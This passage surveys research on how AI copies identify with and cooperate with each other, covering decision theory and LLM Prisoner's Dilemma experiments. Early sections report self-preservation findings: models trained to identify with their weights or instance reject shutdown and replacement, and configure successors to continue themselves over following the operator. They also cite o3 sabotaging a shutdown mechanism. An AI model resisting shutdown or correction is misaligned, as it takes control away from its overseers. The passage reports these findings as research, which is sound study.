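*The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026), cited by Yoshizawa and Kanai, showed that how researchers frame a model's identity can influence its behaviour and what it reports about itself. Two other studies show more clearly how large such effects can be.

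Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI models' names after each. A score of 1 means that a model always favoured its own name, and 0.5 means no preference. Through OpenAI's API, with no instruction naming the model, GPT-4o scored 0.527 for GPT over Gemini. When the researchers added a line telling it that it was ChatGPT, the score rose to 0.943. When they told it instead that it was Gemini, its score for GPT fell to 0.002.

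GPT-4o's weights were the same each time, so one line of context could give two of its copies opposite loyalties. Not every model reversed its preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.989 for Gemini over GPT when it had the correct identity, and 0.556 when it was told it was ChatGPT. Models also favoured an invented AI called Kingo when the instructions gave them that name, which suggests that they were not just repeating praise from their training data. A model gives up nothing by choosing flattering words, though, so the scores may not predict what it would sacrifice for a namesake.

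In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running instance, the model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" referred to and what would end it, and removed any statement in the dialogues about what the model wanted or should do. Even so, the models became more likely to reject a proposal to end whatever they identified with. The rejection rate rose by 45 percentage points for models that identified with their weights and 52 for those that identified with the running instance, but only 8 for those that identified with their goal.

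The researchers then told each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was itself. In a separate scenario, they asked it to approve its own shutdown and replacement by either an identical deployment or an unrelated one. The table gives averages over the five models:

| What the model identified with | Called an identical copy itself | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
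|---|---|---|---|
| No added identity | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without the extra training, the models almost never regarded an exact double as themselves. Sharing weights evidently does not automatically make a model identify with its copies, but a developer can train it to. Hendrycks suggests that an AI that identifies only with its running process might see every fork as a rival. The models in the last row did refuse to make way for a double, although that is milder than rivalry.

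A broader sense of self in a model could cause problems for people. When Hao and Ho let the models configure a more capable successor, the unmodified models chose in 96% of cases to make it follow the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made that choice in 41% to 46% of cases, and most of their other choices made the successor a continuation of themselves.

These were all answers to hypothetical questions, and no model had to divide anything with a copy of itself. A copy might accept being replaced by an identical agent and still hold out for the best price when that agent represents the other client. The researchers also trained each version only once.

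Some weaker evidence comes from models without special training. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often after reading that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But a model that cared nothing for its copies might have reacted the same way to reading that it would never run again.

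### Where one agent ends and another begins

Neither the weights nor the hardware determines where one agent ends and another begins, so someone has to choose. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of self-driving cars. Cars of the same make may all receive the same software updates, based partly on data from one another, so in many ways they form a single system. Yet an owner may expect the car to put the owner's safety first and to keep its location private. If it doesn't, people may refuse to buy such cars, even if wider use would make the roads safer.

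The boundary between agents can vary with the purpose. Conitzer suggests that cars could share all their data while each protects its own occupants, or weigh everyone's safety equally while sharing little data. The company running the two bargaining copies could likewise let them share warnings about fraud but keep each client's price limit private. Designers may also have reason to treat two parts of a system as separate agents when the parts exchange no information, or when one part loses its memory before it starts work for a new user.

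A boundary that ignores the copies' goals can fail. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, in a case where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did. When an operator shuts down one misbehaving copy, the effect on the others likewise depends on whether they count its loss as their own.

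## Is it rational to cooperate with a copy that reasons alike?

Copies that care only about their own results may still have a reason to cooperate. If two copies reason alike, each can expect the other to cooperate if it cooperates and defect if it defects. Philosophers disagree about whether this expectation is a good reason to cooperate, and the debate began long before anyone built AI agents.

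### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma that he set for twenty friends by letter. Each friend gave a single answer, "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect, that applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator earned $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. The friends could not consult one another, and Hofstadter told them to think only of their own winnings.

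Hofstadter hoped the players would all cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, everyone who reasons well must reach the same one. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. A player therefore only has to ask which answer would be better if everybody gave it. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

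Fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had other reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to name him as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who defected with regret, said his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the other answers as fixed.

Hofstadter's argument fits copies of a model better than it fit his friends. His friends had to assume that they were all rational and that there was only one rational answer. Copies need only be alike, since two copies that make the same mistake still make the same choice. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity for much the same reason, and considers this more rigorous than appealing to shared rationality.

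### Evidence and cause

Nagel and Hofstadter relied on different theories of rational choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that it would be best to learn it had chosen. Under causal decision theory, it should consider only what the action causes. The two coding copies that share a test server show the difference, assuming each cares only about its own points. On the evidential view, either choice is evidence that the partner will choose the same, so cooperating is worth 2 points and defecting is worth 1. On the causal view, a copy can't change what its partner does, and defecting earns one more point whatever the partner chooses.

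Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma amounts to two Newcomb problems side by side. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box, and also receives $1 million if a predictor has forecast that the player will leave the $1,000. The predictor could make this forecast by building a replica of the player, putting it in the same situation and watching what it does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who thinks as the player does is such a replica.

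The evidential case for cooperating is strongest for exact copies. As Oesterheld points out, two deterministic copies in the same situation cannot choose differently, so each is choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The causal argument for defecting is that it earns 3 points instead of 2 if the other copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, but the outcomes worth 3 and 0 can't happen. Evidential reasoners who meet their copies also earn more points than causal reasoners who meet theirs. A note in the philosophical dialogue *Newcomb University* mentions this objection to causal decision theory, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?"

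Lewis would defect no matter how alike the partners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. Any copy that cooperated would have earned one point more by defecting, because that would not have changed its partner's choice. On this view, cooperators do well only because their partners cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". For example, someone who avoids the doctor because a visit would be a sign of illness mistakes a sign of health for health itself.

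Whether cooperation is rational depends on whether it matters what a copy would have earned by defecting against a cooperative partner, a position an exact copy could never be in. The causal argument for defecting seems least convincing here, because one calculation produces both choices. But many philosophers disagree. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey on Newcomb's problem in which about 30% of philosophers would take the thousand dollars and about 20% would leave it, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take it.

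Under both theories, an agent that has not yet been copied should commit to cooperating with its copies if it can. Oesterheld imagines a causal reasoner who learns that someone will copy it overnight and make the copies play one another the next day. Its commitment to cooperate will cause every copy to cooperate. A developer training a model is in a similar position, since every copy will inherit whatever tendency the training produces. A developer who wants the copies to do well against one another therefore doesn't need to decide which theory is right.

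The theories can also agree when the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a program that cooperates if its opponent's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching to one that defects, because the other's program would then defect too. Each player's choice of program therefore causes the opponent's action. But copies of a language model usually see only each other's messages, which any other model could imitate.

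### Partners who are only partly alike

Philosophers have mostly discussed exact copies and have treated merely similar partners only informally. Kundu and colleagues define a "similarity equilibrium" that covers both. Suppose all the players are following the same strategy and one of them considers switching. Each partner would make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the old strategy. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no player would expect to gain by switching. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If b is 1, the players must be following whichever shared strategy is best for them all.

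In the coding copies' game, suppose both are defecting, so each gets 1 point. If one switches to cooperating, there is a chance b that its partner does too, giving it 2 points, and a chance 1 − b that it gets nothing:

- value of cooperating = 2b + 0(1 − b) = 2b
- value of defecting = 1

Cooperating is therefore better when b is greater than 1/2. The threshold is the same if both start by cooperating, because continuing is worth 2 and switching to defection is worth b + 3(1 − b), or 3 − 2b. That is less than 2 when b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium above the threshold, and mutual defection is the only one below it.

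This game is equivalent to an exchange of gifts. Each copy starts with 1 point and can give up that point to give its partner 2. If both give, each ends with 2. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the partner has 3. A giver always loses 1 point and gets an expected 2b in return, so giving raises its expected score when b exceeds 1/2, the cost divided by the benefit. When Kundu and colleagues raise the benefit to 5 or 10 and leave the cost at 1, the threshold falls to 1/5 or 1/10.

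The value of b is different from how often two agents agree. Two agents that each toss a fair coin agree half the time, but neither's choice reveals anything about the other's, so b is 0. Lewis had already calculated that evidential reasoners should cooperate if the average chance of a match, over their two possible choices, exceeds (1 + cost/benefit)/2, which is 3/4 for the coding copies.

The two thresholds are consistent. Suppose both copies start by defecting. If one switches to cooperation, the other does too with probability b, and if it keeps defecting, the other is certain to do the same. The average of these two probabilities is (1 + b)/2, which equals 3/4 when b is 1/2. So an operator who finds that two agents agree on 60% of their decisions shouldn't assume that b is 0.6.

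Not every Prisoner's Dilemma has a single threshold. With Hofstadter's payoffs, defecting gains $2 against a cooperator but only $1 against a defector, so cooperating isn't equivalent to giving a simple gift. The similarity equilibrium for two players is then defection up to b = 1/4 and cooperation from b = 2/3. Between these values the players mix the two, for instance cooperating with probability 2/3 when b is 1/2. Some games have no similarity equilibrium for b between 0 and 1, including a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a player can always gain by switching.

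Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models behave, and most of the models they tested cooperated more at higher similarity scores. They acknowledge that a causal decision theorist, who would defect whatever the value of b, would reject the concept as a guide to rational choice.

### How similarity differs from relatedness

The condition b > cost/benefit has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. (Hamilton's rule uses b for the benefit.) Like relatedness, b can be read as a slope. In the gift game, it is the difference between the partner's probability of cooperating if the copy cooperates and if the copy defects.

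But relatedness and similar reasoning lead to cooperation in different ways. A soldier aphid's behaviour spreads through the clones it protects, and the aphid doesn't need to reason. A superrational copy cooperates for its own benefit, because it expects its partner to make the same choice. Nothing has to be inherited, so two unrelated agents could cooperate for this reason if they happened to think alike.

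The difference matters when help can go in only one direction. Suppose one coding copy can free up the server for the other, but the other has no way to return the favour. An aphid could still spread its genes by helping a clone. A selfish copy would gain nothing by helping, even if b were 1, because its partner has no corresponding choice to make. Oesterheld suggests that an agent may have a reason to help anyway if its choice is evidence about what similar agents who can help it will do. Among a thousand copies, some might be able to help one another in a circle, but the copy would need some reason to think so.

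### More than two copies

The more copies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will switch together. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let R be the range of payoffs, from the worst a player can get to the best. In any similarity equilibrium among n players, each player's payoff falls short of what the best shared strategy would give by at most:

R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)

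To see why, suppose one player considers switching to the best shared strategy. If each of the other n − 1 players independently joins with probability b, they all join with probability bⁿ⁻¹. If they all join, the player gets the full benefit. Otherwise, it gets at most R less. In equilibrium, no player gains by switching, so the player's current payoff must be at least the probability-weighted average of these two payoffs.

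With b = 0.95 and two players, the loss is at most 5% of the range. With ten players, 0.95⁹ is about 0.63, so the loss could be as much as 37%. This may be too pessimistic for copies of one model. If a single quirk of the weights decides whether they all join, the nine partners will tend to make the same choice, and the chance that all of them join could be close to 95%.

The actual loss can also be much smaller than the limit. Suppose ten copies can each pay one unit into a common fund, which grows by half and is then split equally among them. A copy gets back 0.15 of its own unit, so contributing costs it 0.85. Each of the nine others has probability b of contributing along with it, which adds 9 × 0.15 × b, or 1.35b. A copy therefore gains by contributing when b is above about 0.63. When b is 0.95, the only equilibrium is for all ten to contribute, and they lose nothing. Adding more copies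 raises the threshold, but never above 2/3.

### When copies receive different inputs

Two copies rarely have exactly the same context, but many differences don't matter. Oesterheld gives the example of two near-copies who receive the same letter in different fonts. Their choices should still match, because the font doesn't affect their reasoning. But if one coding copy has an urgent deadline and the other doesn't, the first may decide that its case is special and flood the queue.

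Small differences can add up. Suppose each difference between two contexts has a 20% chance of making the partner's choice independent. With three such differences, b is 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is just enough for the coding copies to cooperate. With a fourth it falls to about 0.41, and they should defect.

Information about the partner's choice can remove the evidential reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player in a game like Hofstadter's is about to post a card marked "C" when a postal worker with an excellent record of predictions reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice now gives almost no new evidence about theirs, so the evidential reason to cooperate disappears. The same would happen if the postal worker predicted that everyone else would cooperate. If all the players receive such predictions, they will all tend to defect,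 even though each was glad of the information.

A server log could have the same effect on the coding copies. Once a copy has read what its partner did, it has only the extra point from defecting to consider. Two selfish copies that both expect to read the log might therefore do better if neither could read it.

Oesterheld's remedy is to follow the rule one would have committed to before receiving the information, an approach that decision theorists call updateless. Copies with different contexts could then each ask which rule would be best for all of them to follow, and they may reach the same answer. This would be harder for the buyer's and seller's copies because they have different moves to make. Kundu and colleagues define their equilibrium only for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs.

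### Where sameness hurts

Some tasks require copies to act differently. Suppose the two coding copies have two bugs to fix, and each must pick one before it can see the other's choice. If they are deterministic and have identical input, they will always pick the same bug and leave the other unfixed. Further reasoning won't help, because both copies will reason the same way and still pick the same bug.

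They can do better by choosing at random. If each picks the first bug with probability p, they split the work with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is 1/2, so tossing fair coins succeeds half the time. The model's random choice of tokens can replace the coin toss, but it may be biased. If the model gives the first bug a 90% probability, the copies will split the work only 18% of the time. Random choice also works badly in larger groups. Ten copies that each pick one of ten bugs at random will cover all ten about once in 2,800 attempts.

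Hofstadter describes a similar problem in which twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody wins unless exactly one person replies. If they all reason alike and don't randomize, they either all reply or all stay silent, so nobody wins. Their best plan is for each to reply with probability 1/20, which produces a winner about 38% of the time.

Giving each copy a different label solves the bug problem. If one copy's instructions call it "worker 1" and the other's call it "worker 2", each can take the bug with its own number. Differences in context can weaken the case for superrational cooperation, but here the copies need a difference so that they choose different bugs.

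Sameness can also limit what copies learn from each other. Hofstadter imagines two music lovers with almost identical tastes who must choose between two concerts on the same evening. Both will go to the concert they prefer, though each would love to hear the other's report of the one they missed. Two research copies might likewise both read the most promising files, each hoping that the other will read the rest.

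Finally, copies may share their doubts. In another of Hofstadter's examples, twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody pushes a button, but anyone who pushes is guaranteed $100 and leaves those who held back with nothing. Holding back pays more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%. If each of them has an independent 12% chance of pushing, that chance is below 9%. A player who wavers may take this as a sign that the others are wavering too, and so become more inclined to push. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and it could spread especially easily among copies, since each has good reason to think that the others share its hesitation.

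### Working out how alike a partner is

So far the copies have known the value of b. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) develop a theory of how an agent could infer its similarity to others. The agent predicts its own actions as well as what happens around it. It considers many possible worlds, each of which includes the agent itself, and updates their probabilities as it gathers evidence. In some of these worlds its partner reasons as it does, perhaps because both run on the same base model. When the agent considers cooperating, it predicts that in those worlds its partner will cooperate too.

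For example, suppose a coding copy thinks there is a 40% chance that its partner always decides as it does, and a 60% chance that the partner chooses independently, cooperating half the time. Its b is 0.4, so it should defect. It then learns that it and its partner made the same choice in an earlier game against the same third player. That match was certain if the partner always decides as it does, but only 50% likely if the partner chooses independently. The chance that the partner always decides as it does therefore rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57%, and cooperating becomes the better choice. If their choices had differed, that chance would have fallen to zero.

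In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI agents. They propose replacing the Nash equilibrium with an "embedded equilibrium", in which an agent treats its own deliberation as evidence about how a similar partner will deliberate. An agent whose planning leads it towards cooperation therefore expects its partner to be leaning that way too. The researchers report that agents built on foundation models settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas where classical game theory predicts mutual defection.

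An embedded equilibrium depends on how alike the agents really are. The 2025 paper also defines a subjective version, in which each agent does what is best given its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about their similarity. The paper proves that its idealised agents will come close to the subjective version if they initially give the true world some probability. Reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions. The proof also applies to agents that interact repeatedly. If a copy meets a partner only once and overestimates their similarity, it may cooperate, get nothing and have no chance to use what it has learned.

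## What do language models do when they play against copies?

Many language models cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if told that their partner reasons as they do, but some respond just as readily to meaningless signs of similarity. Few experiments have had real copies play each other, and in those, cooperation varied widely with the model and the wording of its instructions.

### From defection to cooperation

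Kundu and colleagues gave nine models the game that the two coding copies face, with the same payoffs of 0 to 3 points. They told each model to maximise its own points in a single round. They also told it that the other agent's decision-making was, say, 70% similar to its own, and that the other agent knew this too. The researchers raised this similarity score from 0 to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten decisions from each model at each step. They chose the scores themselves at this stage, and the prompt referred to the partner only as "the other agent", never as a copy.

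When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The score made a large difference to most of them:

| Model | Behaviour as the score rose from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from full defection to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from full defection to full cooperation |
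| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reached 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then fell back to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more at higher scores |

The six models in the first three rows began to cooperate fully at scores between 60% and 80%, somewhat above the theoretical threshold of 50%. The models responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. When mutual cooperation earned 5 or 10 points instead of 2, which lowers the threshold, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behavior.

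Some models played differently when the prompt said how different the partner was instead of how similar, even though "10% different" and "90% similar" mean the same thing. When told the difference, Gemma cooperated only if it was zero, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini's behavior hardly changed.

### How the models explained their choices

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to classify the reasons each model gave before choosing. All the models gave weight to their own payoff, and few mentioned the total for both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the explanations. The models therefore seem to have cooperated out of self-interest rather than concern for a similar agent, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer.

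In its explanations, Claude Haiku reasoned from the same premise to opposite choices. At a score of 80%, it sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. At 100%, it argued that defecting scores more points whatever the partner does, that a partner who reasons identically will notice this too, and that both will therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini argued the same way. Knowing that a partner will reach the same answer doesn't determine what that answer will be, and a model that has already decided to defect can take the similarity as confirmation.

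The figure of 1.4 depends on what the partner does when it doesn't match. Claude Haiku assumed the partner would do the opposite, so defecting was worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3. On that assumption, cooperating is better only when the score is above 75%. Most models assumed a partner that didn't match would defect, which lowers the threshold to 50%. The prompt didn't specify which assumption was right, and this may be one reason the models switched at different scores.

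More capable models may be more open to superrational arguments. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report published with the model, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Research from 2025 had found the same trend. But these findings come from models' answers to questions about decision theory, and a model that favours the evidential view in its answers might still defect in a game.

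If models treated copies as kin, they would presumably help a copy more than a stranger who was just as likely to make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with strangers whose choices were correlated with their own as with correlated copies. Their apparent preference for copies came from inferring that copies would choose alike, rather than from any particular loyalty to them.

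### Scores that mean little

A similarity score is useful only if it helps predict how the partner will play. To find out whether models check this, Kundu and colleagues told them which benchmark, or standard set of test questions, the score supposedly came from, and instructed them to think hard about how much the benchmark mattered. The models cooperated at about the same rates whether the score measured agreement about Newcomb's problem or about whether it would be fun to drive a bus, even though the first seems more relevant to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

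In some prompts, the score was based on coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to each agent, so it was pure noise. Gemini and Claude Haiku still responded to these scores. DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the scores were meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. In the earlier test, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. People can be similarly suggestible, and tend to be more helpful to a stranger who shares their birthday.

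Naming a benchmark also changed Claude Haiku's behaviour. It cooperated at high rates at scores of about 60% and above, and no longer returned to defection near 100%. Its strange pattern in the first test may therefore reflect the prompt used there more than how the model treats near-identical partners.

The researchers then measured similarity properly. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the score for a pair was the share of questions on which their answers matched. In a second version, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged for itself how similar they were. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma with these scores in their prompts. Mutual defection would give an average of 1 point and mutual cooperation 2:

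| Questions | Average payoff with scores from matching answers | Average payoff with the models' own judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

In the best of these results, similarity scores were among the three most effective ways of getting models to cooperate in a wider comparison that included contracts and mediators. But most of the pairs were made up of different models, so the payoffs are evidence more about similar agents than about copies.

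The last row shows how far models can overrate their similarity. They often gave different answers to the expert questions, so scores based on matching answers were low and nearly all of them defected. But when they read one another's explanations, they judged themselves very similar and cooperated. Overrating their similarity raised the average payoff but left trusting models open to exploitation. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every score, so a partner that cooperates because it thinks the two are alike gets nothing, while GPT-5.4 mini gets 3 points.

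High scores based on real answers can mislead too, because agreement doesn't show that a partner would change its choice along with the model. Almost any two models will agree on the very easy moral dilemmas, such as whether a lifeguard should rescue someone struggling in the water.

The models cooperated much less when three players could each contribute one point to a shared fund that grew by half. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, Claude Haiku stopped cooperating entirely, and only Gemini still cooperated at high rates once the score reached 60%. The theoretical threshold in this game is again 50%, so the incentives don't explain the drop. The reasoning may have been harder for the models, or they may have given too much weight to the chance that both partners would join them. At a score of 50% that chance is 25%, but a player also gains when just one of the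 others joins.

### Why repeated games are different

In a single round, a selfish copy's only reason to cooperate is that its partner may make the same choice. In a repeated game it has another, because a partner who suffers a defection can retaliate. Suppose the two coding copies play ten rounds, and one of them uses a strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats whatever the other player did last. The other copy's total depends on what it does:

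- Cooperating in all ten rounds earns 20 points.
- Defecting in all ten earns 3 + 9 × 1 = 12.
- Cooperating nine times and then defecting earns 18 + 3 = 21.

Cooperating in a repeated game benefits a player even if its partner is a completely different model, so high cooperation isn't evidence that copies trust each other as copies. The last round is more informative, because neither player can retaliate afterward. Game theorists argue that perfectly rational players should defect in the last round, and therefore in the round before it, since nothing they do there can affect the last one, and so on back to the first.

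*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study was not a test of copies, because sixteen of the models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as themselves, and the other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies such as tit for tat. These two models therefore faced different opponents, but that probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its partner had cooperated in the previous round.

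Models with fairly similar overall cooperation rates behaved very differently in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and cooperated 57% of the time in the last. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that they may not have considered that the other player can't retaliate after the last round.

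The same data give a rough idea of how two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 might play against each other. The model cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If both copies followed these averages and began by cooperating, each would cooperate 92.8% of the time in the second round, about 59% in the tenth and about 38% late in a much longer game. Cooperation can therefore decline even when both copies usually return favours, because each would occasionally defect without provocation and its partner would nearly always retaliate. Real copies might do better, since these averages come from games against fixed strategies, some of which were hostile.

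In repeated games, the number of past rounds a model sees can also affect how often it cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied the number of earlier rounds shown in the prompt. In one social dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round and 25% when it saw 80. Gemma-3-12B nearly always cooperated, however long the history. Neither model explained its reasoning before choosing in these games, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-OSS-20B was retaliating for earlier defections or handling long prompts poorly.

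### Telling a model that it faces itself

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested an earlier generation of models in a 20-round game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number into a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and the players split it equally, so with two players, each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. Some prompts described the partner as "another AI agent", and others gave the name of the player's own model.

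In the first two studies, the models were told they were playing themselves, but GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In the first study, models instructed to put collective welfare first generally contributed less when told they were playing themselves, while models with selfish instructions contributed more. Only Llama 4 showed no clear pattern. The differences reached about 4 points out of 10. Long and Teplica suggest that the models may have become wary of a partner with abilities like their own, but are unsure because the models rarely mentioned playing themselves.

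The second study casts some doubt on the size of these effects. The researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the partner's name every round and no longer asked for reasons. When both players had selfish instructions, the name raised GPT-4o's average contribution by 3.0 points in the first study but only 0.1 in the second. When both had collective instructions, it lowered the average by 2.3 points in the first study and 0.5 in the second. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a complaint about the seventh reminder of its partner's name. The constant reminders may partly explain why the effects were larger in the first study.

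The third study used real copies. Four instances of the same model played together with identical instructions, in 50 games for each version of the prompt. Telling the models that they were playing copies made a statistically significant difference in 7 of 12 comparisons. With collective instructions, it raised contributions by up to 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and up to 1.5 for Llama 4. In the first study, it had lowered both models' contributions when both players had collective instructions. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 gave more and Llama 4 gave less. None of the differences for GPT-4o was significant.

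The change in the third study could mean that models respond better to true claims about copies than to false ones, but it could also be because the study had four players instead of two. The players were copies whichever prompt they saw, so the study measured the effect of telling copies what they are. It didn't compare copies with a mixed group of models, so it doesn't show whether copies cooperate more.

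### Real copies and the word "cooperate"

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models each play a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. When prompted for only an action, copies of the three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in every round of every game. Copies of the small Llama-3-8B defected almost every time.

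The larger models cooperated as fully with each other as with their own copies. Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B never defected against each other, although they come from different companies. When one of the larger models played Llama-3-8B, both players soon settled into defection. The larger models habitually cooperated with any partner that cooperated back, and being copies made no difference.

This cooperation was also easy to disrupt. When the models reasoned step by step before choosing, copies of Llama-3-70B almost always defected, and copies of the two Qwen models moved most of the way towards mutual defection, though results varied a lot between games. Renaming the actions had a similar effect. When "Cooperate" and "Defect" were replaced with "Circle" and "Square" and the payoff structure stayed the same, the three larger models cooperated between 36% and 52% of the time. In six newly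 generated dilemmas with these neutral names, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

The researchers found signs of this inside Llama-3-8B. In its later layers, the model's calculations swung strongly towards cooperation before the final layer returned them to defection. The late swing appeared when the prompt contained the words "Cooperate" and "Defect", and disappeared when it used neutral names. The researchers could raise the model's probability of cooperating from zero to 92.5% by adjusting a single internal value.

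Given results like these, simple games can show only so much about how copies behave at work. The Prisoner's Dilemma is common in training data, so a model may be repeating an answer it learned there. The coding copies on their shared server would see no action called "Defect". They would have to notice that running extra tests harms someone else, perhaps while a user was pressing them to finish. They could also talk to each other, unlike the players in most of these games. The models in those games play only for points, so they give up nothing of value when they cooperate.

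Details that leave the strategy unchanged can still affect the results. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested six models in five languages, with payoffs from a hundredth of the usual size to a thousand times as large. Differences between the models accounted for 45% of the variation in cooperation, differences in how they responded to payoff size for another 19%, and differences in how they responded to language for 18%. A cooperation rate from one English prompt therefore does not reliably predict how a model's copies will behave in other languages or with other payoffs.

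Results also go out of date quickly. The models in these experiments came out before September 2026, and Kundu and colleagues limited which models they tested partly to keep costs down. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar series of releases. If a company upgrades all its agents at once, the copies could treat one another quite differently afterward.

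### Withholding help that costs nothing

Copies can fail to help one another even when they have nothing to gain by it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten agents running on the same model in a setting that resembles office work. The agents started with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always had two tasks to complete, each requiring four pieces, and a public directory showed who held what. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

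Simple software that always asked for what it needed and always shared what it had completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The first column of figures below shows how much of this total the models achieved. To find out what was going wrong, the researchers also ran versions in which software made all the requests, so that the agents mainly had to share, and versions in which software answered every request, so that the agents only had to ask and submit their work:

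| Model | Agents did everything | Software made the requests | Software answered the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
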